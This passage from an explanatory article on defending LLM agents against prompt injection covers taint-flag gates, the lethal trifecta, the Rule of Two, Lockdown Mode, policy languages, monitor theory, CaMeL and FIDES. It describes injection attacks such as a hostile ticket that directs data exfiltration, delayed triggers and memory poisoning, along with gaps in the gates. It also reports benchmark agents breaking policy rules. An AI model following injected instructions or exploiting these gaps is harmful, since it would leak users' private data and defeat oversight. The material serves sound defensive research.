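| B and C | A programming agent that changes a company's internal systems | A filter selects data according to who wrote it. People review material that the filter wrongly excluded. |

Each of these designs narrows the remaining property until the developer considers it harmless, but none removes it entirely. The travel assistant still makes bookings, the research assistant still holds whatever the user typed, and the programming agent still reads data that somebody wrote. Each design's safety therefore depends on how well the narrowing works. For example, the filter on authors would admit a hostile instruction sent from a trusted colleague's hijacked account.

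When a task needs all three properties, Meta's rule forbids the agent to work autonomously and requires a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The alternative is to start a new session with an empty context.

### The gate, step by step

A developer can implement either rule as a short program inside the harness. The program uses taint labels, which record that data, or a whole session, came from an untrusted or private source. The session has two of these labels, stored as flags that are off at the start. One records whether the agent has read untrusted content, and the other records whether it has read private data.

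Before each tool call, the gate does the following:

1. It looks up the labels of the proposed call. These depend on the tool and sometimes on its arguments. Fetching a public web page is both untrusted and external, for example, while fetching a page from the company's own network may be neither.
2. It adds those labels to the flags that are already set.
3. If the combined set lacks any of the three labels, the harness runs the call and saves the new flags.
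4. If the set is complete, the harness refuses the call, asks a person, or requires a fresh session.

If *F* is the set of flags and *L* the set of labels on the proposed call, the gate computes *F* ∪ *L* and intervenes when the result is {untrusted, private, external}. External communication needs no flag because a message sent before the agent read anything private cannot have leaked private data. The gate therefore only has to check whether the current call communicates externally.

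Suppose that the email assistant's owner types "answer anything urgent", and that the first unread message is from a stranger who wants to meet off an afternoon train:

| Proposed call | Labels of the call | Combined set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the stranger's email | untrusted, private | untrusted, private | Allow, and set both flags |
| Save a draft reply | none | untrusted, private | Allow |
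| Search the web for the train time | untrusted, external | all three | Intervene |
| Send the reply | external | all three | Intervene |

Opening one email from a stranger sets both the untrusted-content flag and the private-data flag. The message is untrusted because a stranger wrote it, and private because it sits in the owner's mailbox and an honest sender may have written about an illness or a contract. The gate then blocks every outgoing call, whether or not the sender is malicious.

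The gate's decision also depends on the order of the agent's actions. If the assistant had looked up the train before opening any mail, the gate would have allowed the search. The developer can also define the labels more finely, so that a reply to someone in the owner's address book does not count as external. However, data can sometimes leak through an approved destination too.

When the gate intervenes, refusing the action is the most secure response, but it leaves the task unfinished. Asking a person for approval lets the task continue but depends on that person's attention. Willison cites figures from Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with paid testers, in which only 13.6% of the testers refused a clearly dangerous command, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. A gate should ask less often than a system that seeks approval for every risky step, but it would still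 ask forty times a day for an email assistant that sends forty replies a day.

Meta hopes that other models, which it calls oversight agents, will eventually handle some of the approvals. The gate would then trigger a content check, which would decide the outcome. The owner would be interrupted less often, but an attack could succeed whenever the oversight agent missed it.

### A working example

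*Innocent until combined*, by Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja, describes such a gate for Omnigent, an open-source system in early release. The test agent handles customer support with three tools, one each for reading internal documents, reading customers' tickets and sending email. An attacker files a ticket containing a seemingly routine note about renewals, which tells the agent to fetch the latest revenue figures and send a copy to an outside address.

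Without the gate, the agent did as the ticket instructed. It had permission to take each action, so checking each action separately would have found nothing wrong. With the gate on, reading the ticket and the revenue document set both flags, and the gate blocked the email. In another run, a customer asked for a password-reset link. The agent read no private data, and its reply went out normally.

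The demonstration shows that the gate works on one scripted attack, but it gives no error rates. Sinha and colleagues say the gate produces no false positives on work that involves only one leg of the trifecta. However, many real support tickets need both a private lookup and a reply to the customer, and the gate would block that reply even if the ticket were legitimate.

Unlike the steps above, Omnigent's rule blocks an outgoing call only if both flags were already set. Suppose an agent has read private data and now fetches its first public web page. The union rule intervenes because the fetch is both external and untrusted. Omnigent's rule, as stated, would allow the fetch because the untrusted flag is not yet set. This permits more ordinary work and does not help an attack carried by the page, since the request leaves before any of the page's text reaches the model. But the rule does not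 stop an agent from putting private details into a web search by mistake.

A person sets the labels in Omnigent's configuration, and the agent cannot change them. Otherwise an injected instruction could cause the agent to relabel the revenue document as public. Omnigent sets the private flag only when a search returns private data. This avoids unnecessary blocks, but an empty result can also reveal private information. For example, if a search for a merger agreement finds nothing, that suggests no merger is planned.

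### Why the flags have to persist

Each email stays in the agent's context, so an instruction in the second email can still take effect at the fortieth tool call. An attacker can also write the instruction so that the agent follows it only once the owner mentions invoices. If the gate cleared the untrusted flag after a few harmless calls, an attacker could bypass it with an instruction that takes effect later.

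The gate also cannot clear the flag once the hostile wording is no longer visible. Cai and Wen (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Agent* that untrusted input can spread through an agent without being copied word for word. The model may rephrase it, base a decision on it, or save it to memory and retrieve it in another session. Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for these routes in records of what an agent has already done, so it can help explain a leak but not block one in progress. A session flag is much cruder. It treats everything the model produces after reading a stranger's email as possibly influenced by that email, so it doesn't need to trace the influence. More precise systems label individual values instead of the whole session.

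An attacker can use memory that lasts between sessions to get around a gate that starts each session with its flags off. On Monday, a stranger's email might cause the assistant to save a note that the owner's accountant has a new address. On Friday, a new session loads that note along with the owner's real preferences. If the gate treats all saved notes as trusted, it will treat the attacker's note the same way as the owner's preferences.

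Private data can also escape through saved memory. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a budget for one user and later reveals it to another. The paper concludes that taint marks must persist across sessions. The harness therefore has to store the marks with each saved note and set the matching flags whenever it loads the note.

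*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) treats everything a model produces after processing contaminated content as contaminated until a procedure outside the model clears it. The model cannot clear its own output, since the attacker may be steering it. The rule must also apply when a gate requires a fresh session, because a summary passed from the old session may contain the attacker's instruction.

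Meta's post doesn't make clear whether "change state" includes changes to an agent's internal state, such as its memory. One security commentator raised this question in response to the post and thought it would be crucial for agents that keep permanent notes.

Under strict persistence, most of the email assistant's notes would carry both the untrusted and private labels after a few weeks, so new sessions would routinely begin with both flags set. The owner could read and approve a note, or code could reduce it to a form that cannot contain an instruction, such as a calendar date. Either step would remove the untrusted label, but the note may still need the private label, as with the date of a medical appointment.

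### Switching from one pair to another

An agent can change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C, so it can browse the open web and send requests anywhere but has no access to private data. When it needs the company's internal systems, the harness disables communication, and the agent continues with A and B. The agent can't leak private data because it loses the ability to communicate before it reads any.

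The harness must close the channel before it opens the internal systems, or the agent will briefly have all three properties. It also cannot reverse the switch. The context now holds both the web pages and the private data, so if the agent were reconnected, an instruction in a web page could make it send that data out. This is why Meta calls the switch one-way. The agent needs a fresh session to communicate again.

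Meta mentions only communication in this example, but by Meta's definition of C, the harness would also have to withdraw any tool that changes state. Otherwise, a web page the agent read in the first phase could still make it delete company records in the second.

### Fixed before the start or tracked during the session

A simpler gate decides once, before the agent runs. *Lethal-trifecta security model* describes such a gate in Bernstein, a program that launches and coordinates coding agents. A table records which of the three capabilities each tool gives an agent. Before starting an agent, Bernstein combines the labels of all its tools and refuses to start it if they cover all three capabilities. Bernstein treats any tool missing from the table as having all three, so if a developer forgets to label a tool, it blocks any agent that uses that tool instead of letting a possibly unsafe one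 run.

This gate finishes its check before the model receives any text, so it needs no flags and the agent cannot influence its decision. But it must treat every tool the agent has as one it will use. It would never start an email assistant that can both read strangers' mail and send replies, even on a day when the assistant only needs to send one message that the owner dictated. A gate that tracks the session would let that message through, but it must see every call and keep its flags correct throughout, so it can fail in more ways.

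Bernstein's table covers connections to 19 coding agents or types of agent, and 16 of them carry all three labels by default, so the fixed rule often blocks coding agents. To run one of those 16, an operator must either restrict its tools first or set the gate to record violations without blocking them. Bernstein recommends the second option only while a team is trying out unfamiliar tools.

Both kinds of gate depend on their labels. Bernstein's documentation gives a README file from a downloaded package as an example of untrusted input, yet the table labels the file-reading tool as private only. If an agent had just that tool and the one for uploading code, the gate would count two capabilities and accept the list, although a hostile README could contain instructions to upload the private files beside it. The gate has two other acknowledged gaps: it does not distinguish a comment on a public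 page from one on a private page, and it cannot detect network traffic outside the tools the operator has declared.

Such a gate can formally guarantee that no agent starts with a forbidden combination of labels, but not that the labels accurately describe what the tools do.

### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI has deployed the fixed approach on a large scale. In February, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for organisations on the company's enterprise, education and healthcare plans. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones. The setting targets external communication and leaves the other two parts of the trifecta in place.

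ChatGPT normally fetches live web pages, so an injected instruction could make it send private data out inside a web address. In Lockdown Mode, it reads only stored copies of pages. These may still include the hostile page, but no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker receives no data.

The setting also turns off Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, and Deep Research, which searches many sources for one report. ChatGPT stops showing images in ordinary responses and can't download files for analysis. Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reports that on personal accounts, the June release blocked live connections to other services and any action that would write to them. It still allowed connectors whose data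 OpenAI had already copied, because searching a copy doesn't trigger a live request.

According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, and it does not affect network access in Codex, the company's programming agent. In workspaces that an employer manages, it does not automatically disable every connected app. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises them against allowing any write action whose effects an attacker might be able to see. Whether an attacker might see the effects is a useful test for external communication in general, because a comment on a public page can carry stolen data as well as an email can.

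Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat. If that chat already contains private data and a hostile document, turning the setting off completes the trifecta by letting the agent send data out again. A one-way switch would not allow this.

OpenAI states that Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen" and that enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and newly discovered techniques may still pose a risk. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the security company Check Point soon found a way to extract data despite the setting. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* dates OpenAI's fix to 18 September 2026.

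Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the design because it removes a leg of the trifecta deterministically, with no AI system making the decision. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI says that most users do not need the setting, and it relies on other protections for them, including monitoring and limits on data leaving through web addresses. Both positions can hold if most people are unlikely to attract a determined attacker, but an attacker can use a mass email to reach people without singling them out.

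### Harm with only two capabilities

A gate that follows the trifecta exactly can allow serious damage. Suppose the email assistant has opened a stranger's message and proposes to delete the owner's whole mailbox. Deletion sends nothing out, so the combined set of labels is still only untrusted and private, and the gate allows the call. To follow the Rule of Two, the developer would widen the external label to cover every call that changes state. The gate would then stop the deletion, but it would also stop the assistant from saving a draft, which changes the mailbox, unless the developer judged drafts harmless.

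Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his weblog, praised Meta's rule for covering this kind of damage but found a gap in it. Meta's diagram had marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrustworthy input combined with the power to change state. Willison objected that this pair can cause harm even when the agent has no private data. For example, a research assistant that reads a hostile page and can fill in forms anywhere might post spam or place false orders. He noted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

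Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not matter to its user's security, as in an isolated test environment. This answers much of the objection but makes B harder to apply, because the developer has to identify every system in which an unwanted change would matter. The definition also centres on the agent's user, so it largely leaves out the website that receives the spam.

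Meta changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk" and explained that following the rule is necessary but not sufficient for security. The guideline lists dangers that the rule does not address, including agents' own mistakes. For example, the rule would let an internal programming agent with B and C act without approval, even though it could misread an engineer's request and wipe a production database.

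Agents with A and B can also do harm through their answers. The forged invoice described earlier can still work when the assistant cannot send or change anything, because the owner may pay into the account given in the assistant's answer. A gate on the assistant's tools cannot stop a person from acting on bad advice.

Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, made a broader criticism at a conference in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports Fogel's view that the trifecta and the Rule of Two help limit damage but are not "complete defenses". Fogel also says that research has shown attacks succeeding with only two of the properties, though the article does not identify the research. The mailbox deletion and the forged invoice show how such attacks are possible, but neither contradicts Willison's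 original argument, which concerned only data theft.

Meta's rule can also be challenged because it applies only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Someone could accept the rule and argue that auto mode now meets this condition, since no attack succeeded in 720 attempts. Meta does not specify what detection rate would count as reliable. Willison regards 99% as a failing grade in application security, so a low miss rate on a fixed set of attacks would not be enough for him.

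## Which safety rules can ordinary code enforce?

A capability gate limits which tools an agent can combine, but an agent can also do damage with a single permitted tool. For example, an airline's customer-service agent needs a tool for cancelling tickets, but it could use that tool to cancel the wrong customer's ticket. To prevent this, the harness has to check the details of each call against the airline's rules.

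### Five kinds of rule

Hong and colleagues illustrate the main kinds with an airline agent that can look up flights and customers and cancel tickets.

An argument precondition tests the values in a tool call before the tool runs. In the ownership check described earlier, for example, the harness refuses `cancel_ticket` unless the ticket belongs to the customer. A precondition can also depend on the airline's current records, such as those showing whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

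A schema constraint restricts the form of the model's output. Each output must be either a message to the customer or a call to an existing tool with all its required fields, so the harness rejects a cancellation call without a ticket number.

Some rules require one step to come before another. For example, the harness can block every other tool until `authenticate_user` has succeeded. This requires a record of earlier calls. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. These rules can require that an event has happened at some point, that a condition held at the previous relevant event, or that it has held continuously since an earlier event.

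With hard-coded confirmation, the harness itself displays the proposed cancellation and waits for the customer to accept. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact call and accepts it only once, so agreeing to cancel one ticket does not authorise the agent to cancel another.

A response template replaces the model's wording with fixed text. After a cancellation, the harness displays a standard summary, so the model cannot misstate the refund in that message.

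These checks are only as reliable as the facts they use. In Hong and colleagues' version of the ownership check, the agent supplies the customer's ID as an extra argument, and the code compares it with the ID on the ticket. A deceived agent could supply the ticket owner's ID and pass the check, so the harness should take the ID from the customer's login. LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and its own log of events, so a hostile note claiming that the customer has already agreed does not affect the check. In the tests, however, a language model replaced the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

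### Writing a rule in a policy language

Developers can write these checks as ordinary functions. A policy language keeps the rules separate from the rest of the program, which makes them easier for people to review and for software to analyse. In Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to control agents' tools, two rules about cancellations might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
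  action == Action::"cancel_ticket",
  resource is Ticket
)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"cancel_ticket",
  resource
)
when { resource.partlyFlown };
```

The principal is the customer the agent is acting for, the action is the tool call, and the resource is the ticket. Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule covers, so a customer cannot cancel a stranger's ticket. A matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`, so customers cannot cancel their own tickets after flying part of the trip. According to *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, evaluation always finishes and always gives the same answer for the same request, data and rules.

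AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that Cedar evaluates each rule independently, using only the request and the data supplied with it. To enforce an order of steps, the harness would therefore have to supply the relevant history, such as a field recording whether the customer has logged in.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a policy language designed for agents. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, sets conditions on its arguments, and specifies what happens if the harness blocks the call. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list received by email, which includes sending a summary to the user's own account on the messaging service Slack. The policy allows `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`, the user's account name. A hostile email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to someone else, but the harness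 blocks the call because no rule allows `send_email`.

In Progent, a language model writes a policy for each task and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow any tool call that the old one did not. Progent applies a narrower policy automatically but requires approval for a broader one, so a deceived model cannot expand the agent's permissions on its own.

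Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections. Progent achieved this even when the test setup approved every policy expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

How well this works depends on how much information the user's request contains. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model, and 5.6% of attacks still succeeded. Twelve of the sixteen successful attacks involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so the model could not derive a rule about the right account.

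A rule can also have a formal structure but depend on a rough judgement. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a triggering event, a test and a response. One rule is triggered before a money transfer, tests whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so requires the user's approval. Another test, `is_destructive_cmd`, looks for commands such as `rm`, so it has the same weaknesses as the text patterns discussed earlier. Another possible response is to have the language model examine its own plan.

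### How many requirements can code check?

Hong and colleagues investigated how many of the things people want from a safe agent could become rules of this kind. They reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing agents). Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. So 85% stated no requirement that anyone could verify from a record of the agent's actions.

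In one benchmark, agents are supposed to refuse to forge a passport, but they are never told to put safety ahead of the user's request. Another has two almost identical questions about whether a sales lead qualifies, and the agent is supposed to answer one and reject the other as a breach of privacy.

Only seven benchmarks stated verifiable requirements, and two of those had separate rules for each task. The other five had general rules, and all tested agents built for a particular domain. An airline agent has a fixed set of tools, so its developers can list the actions it must not take. Such a list is much harder to write for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

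Hong and colleagues then examined the requirements for three benchmarks: τ²-bench, which includes airline customer service; CAR-bench, for an in-car voice assistant; and MedAgentBench, for an assistant that works with medical records.

| Benchmark | Requirements code could enforce | Share of those that argument checks alone could cover |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 42 of 51 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 17 of 18 (94%) | 65% |
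| MedAgentBench | 34 of 57 (60%) | 47% |

Altogether, code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Argument checks, schema constraints, confirmations or templates were enough for 88 of those 93 (95%). The other five, all medical, needed either rules about the order of steps or information-flow control, which tracks where data goes.

The 74% figure applies to an unusual group of benchmarks, because Hong and colleagues could examine only policies with verifiable requirements. The share would probably be lower for the expectations behind the other 85% of benchmarks. Only two of the three policies came from the benchmarks themselves. MedAgentBench had none, so they asked GPT-5.2 to write verifiable requirements for it and added others from an automated hazard analysis. Without MedAgentBench the share rises to 86%, but the sample then covers only airline service and cars. They consider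 74% a conservative lower bound, because other engineers might find ways to enforce more of the requirements.

The number of rules of each kind also does not show how often agents break them. Rules about the order of actions were rare in Hong and colleagues' count, but Sankar and colleagues found that 411 of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench broke such a rule. Usually the agent had acted before identifying the customer or reading the relevant record. However, 164 of the 411 broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

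### What happens when code enforces the rules

In their third study, Hong and colleagues gave agents the full policy in the prompt and ran them first without enforcement code, then with code that enforced the requirements the researchers had implemented. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both since superseded.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
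|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With guardrails, the violation rate was always zero, because the same code that defined a violation also blocked it. The rates without guardrails are more informative. Even GPT-5, with every requirement in its prompt, broke at least one enforceable requirement in a fifth of the airline tasks, and another 10% of those tasks were unclear. When a check needed information that the original tools did not request, the researchers paused the run to ask the model for it and counted a failure to supply it as a violation.

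Agents completed more tasks with guardrails in every comparison, but the airline gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for GPT-5). The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. However, when the MedAgentBench agent used the benchmark's original, more general tools, it completed 64% of tasks without guardrails, and the improvement from that figure to 67% was not significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that guardrails help because the agent receives an error message naming the requirement it broke and can then try a permitted alternative.

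LeanGuard's results partly support this explanation. Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. The agents carried out at least 33 prohibited calls without LeanGuard and none with it. Task completion was 72.7% without LeanGuard, 68.9% when the harness reported only that a call had not run, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The drop to 70.9% was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two kinds of message. Together, the studies give good evidence that well-designed rules need not reduce task completion much, and weaker evidence that they increase it.

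### Turning a written policy into correct rules

A formal guarantee covers the rule in the code, which may differ from what its author meant. In an example from AWS's documentation, the English requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the Cedar rule tests for amounts below $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

Larger mistakes are common when language models draft the rules. NOMOS, a system built by Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules and then checks them for structural faults. It had to repair or reject 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. One clause required authentication before any action, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools for logging in. Another draft rule would have required a customer's confirmation just to check a flight's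 status.

After these corrections, the share of state-changing airline calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The 66.3% figure depends on how the researchers interpreted the confirmation requirement. If one confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the unprotected agent's violation rate was 36.8%.

Structural checks can find a rule that cannot work, but they miss a working rule that doesn't do what was intended. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate English requirements into Cedar for 200 cases with known correct policies. Only 66% of the model's policies allowed exactly the right requests. The figure rose to 89% when their system split each policy into small statements for review and used a solver to check the result.

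In one example, a rule allows band members to download their own band's new album. If the programmer records "band member" as a general role, members of any band can download it. No later check can detect this mistake, because the rule is consistent with the definitions it uses. A reviewer has to notice that the definition of "band member" is wrong.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

A program that only watches and blocks also cannot enforce some precise rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes a system's steps and halts the system before a step that would break a rule. An agent's harness usually refuses the call and reports an error instead of halting the agent, but Schneider showed that adding this option does not let the monitor enforce any more rules.

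Let σ be a run, meaning the sequence of steps an agent takes, and let *P*(σ) be true if the run obeys the rule. To be enforceable, a rule must meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. A breach is permanent. If *P*(τ) is false for a partial run τ, then *P*(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The monitor cannot let a breach pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
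3. Every breach shows after a finite number of steps. If *P*(σ) is false, then *P* is already false for the first *i* steps of σ, for some number *i*.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, which require that some identifiable bad event never happens. For example, an agent breaks the rule "No message to an unlisted address" at the step where it sends such a message, and nothing it does later can undo the breach. The monitor can recognise that step from the run so far, and the harness can block the call before it runs.

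Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in one that allows both actions, and when the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the other, which blocks sending. The private-data flag in a capability gate works in much the same way.

By contrast, "every customer who pays eventually receives a ticket" is not a safety property. However long the customer has waited, the agent might still issue the ticket, so no finite run is enough to establish a breach. The monitor can block any other action between the payment and the ticket, but it cannot prevent the agent from stopping after the payment. A harness that could issue the ticket itself could enforce more, but it would be doing more than watching and blocking.

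A monitor that works by halting the agent can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. A rule that customers must never wait more than 60 seconds is a safety property, because any breach is clear after a finite time, but the monitor can't enforce it because the clock keeps running after the agent is halted. A monitor also can't enforce a strict ban on information flow. It can enforce only rules that can be checked on each run separately, and whether a message reveals a secret can depend on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. Monitors therefore have to enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending after reading.

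The rule "This text is not manipulative" is unenforceable for a more basic reason, which is that people have no agreed definition of manipulation precise enough for a program to compute *P*. If they had one, a breach could show in a finite run, because a manipulative message is finite.

A developer could fill the gap with a classifier and block every message that scores above 0.8 for manipulation. The monitor would then ensure that no message with a score above 0.8 goes out, which is a valid safety property. But the guarantee would apply only to the score, so a manipulative message that scored 0.3 would still reach the customer.

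### Requirements that need judgement

Hong and colleagues found four recurring themes among the 33 requirements that code could not enforce. Some concern tone, such as a rule that a medical assistant should remain neutral. Others forbid the agent to make up facts. Code can check whether a flight number exists, but not whether every sentence of a free-form explanation is supported by the airline's records. A third group sets the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before discussing the trip. The rest require common sense. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, so applying the rule requires judging what counts as asking.

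Developers need heuristic checks for requirements that can only be judged by interpreting language. For example, a second model can compare a reply with the information the tools returned and flag unsupported statements.

How many safety rules code can enforce depends on what the code can observe. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) estimates that about two thirds of τ²-bench's airline requirements are procedural, including that the customer has agreed to a booking. Hong and colleagues concluded that code could enforce 82% of the benchmark's requirements. The estimates differ partly because Hong and colleagues let the developer add a confirmation step that code can verify, whereas *PolicyGuard* considers checks that receive only a tool call's arguments.

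Kang and colleagues compared such checks with a model judge that reads the whole conversation. They ran 50 airline tasks four times each and counted the tasks that the agent completed correctly every time:

| Agent | No guardrail | Code that checks arguments | Model judge that reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

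The code made Claude better at refusing prohibited requests, but it also blocked many legitimate bookings and changes. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, a simpler version of the judge that could not see the conversation approved no changes in 104 runs of tasks that required one. These results favour the judge, but the sample is small, the differences for individual models could partly be chance, and Kang and colleagues designed the judge.

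Checks on tool calls also cannot stop harm in the reply itself. In Sankar and colleagues' tests of customer-service and travel agents, attacks of this kind succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent has the same gap, and that it cannot stop attacks that use only permitted calls, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

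Sometimes a developer can replace a vague requirement with a stricter one that code can check. Schneider explains that this is safe because any run that obeys the stricter rule also obeys the original. The stricter rule may also forbid harmless actions, and in the extreme case a rule that forbids everything satisfies every safety requirement. Hong and colleagues suggest a stricter design for the order of a booking conversation. One agent collects the customer's details, and the harness starts another agent to discuss the trip only after the first has finished.

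The paper also describes a weaker rule, in which the harness blocks the compensation tool until the customer sends a message consisting of exactly the word "compensation". The agent could still break the original policy by offering compensation in conversation, but it could not pay any until the customer sent that word. The rule would frustrate a customer who wrote "I want my money back", so a button for requesting compensation would probably work better. The airline would still need a heuristic check to catch offers in the agent's replies.

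## How can data flows be controlled after the model has been deceived?

A check on a tool call's arguments can confirm that an address is in the address book, but not whether it came from the owner or from a hostile email. Several designs therefore record where each value came from. They assume that any model that reads strangers' text will sometimes follow instructions in it, and they limit what that model can affect.

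### A reader without tools

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the owner's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes material between them.

If the owner asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works as follows:

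1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and reports only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the owner.

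An email containing the instruction "delete all my mail" can corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model that reads the email has no delete tool. The privileged model must not read the summary, because the quarantined model, if deceived, may copy the attack into it. Willison allowed the privileged model to read the quarantined model's output only when it is a choice from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because the controller can verify that the answer is on the list.

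Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and one mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a hostile summary to persuade the owner to paste private data into the attacker's website.

The pattern also leaves a gap that Willison acknowledged in 2025. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model looks up Bob's address in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model then calls the right tool at the right time, but the document goes to the attacker.

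### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this gap in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts work together:

- **The planner** is the privileged model. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request and trusted information such as the tool descriptions.
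- **The quarantined model** extracts values from text, such as a date or an address. The program calls it like any other function.
- **The interpreter** runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches labels to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
- **A policy** is a Python function that the interpreter runs before a tool call. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

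In CaMeL, the program determines which tool calls can happen and under what conditions, a property called control-flow integrity. Hostile text cannot add a call, but it can change the values that pass through the program, so CaMeL also needs labels and policies.

Because the whole plan exists before anything runs, other software can check it first. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a finite model and examines every path through it. One of their example plans reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends a message there. Under a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source, CaMeLoT would reject this plan before the agent made any calls. The planner would then receive the path that broke the rule as feedback and try again.

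CaMeLoT can also require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent resolves or escalates an open incident ticket before it finishes. Schneider's monitors cannot enforce such a rule because they only watch and block. However, CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because its model allows each loop to run any number of times.

### How labels combine

Information-flow control is the general method of attaching labels to data and using them to decide where the data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Each value has two labels:

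- The **integrity** label is *trusted* or *untrusted*, depending on whether an attacker could have influenced the value.
- The **confidentiality** label is *public* or *secret*. A more detailed version lists the people who may read the value.

When the agent derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, it labels *z* with the join of the labels of *x* and *y*, written ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), which keeps the restrictions of both. A mixture of trusted and untrusted data is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol can read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan can read another, only Bob and Carol can read a summary of both. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of its context a language model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the joined label of the entire context.

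FIDES checks labels just before a tool call, using two basic policies:

- A call with serious consequences may run only if trusted data led to it.
- A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is one of the data's permitted readers.

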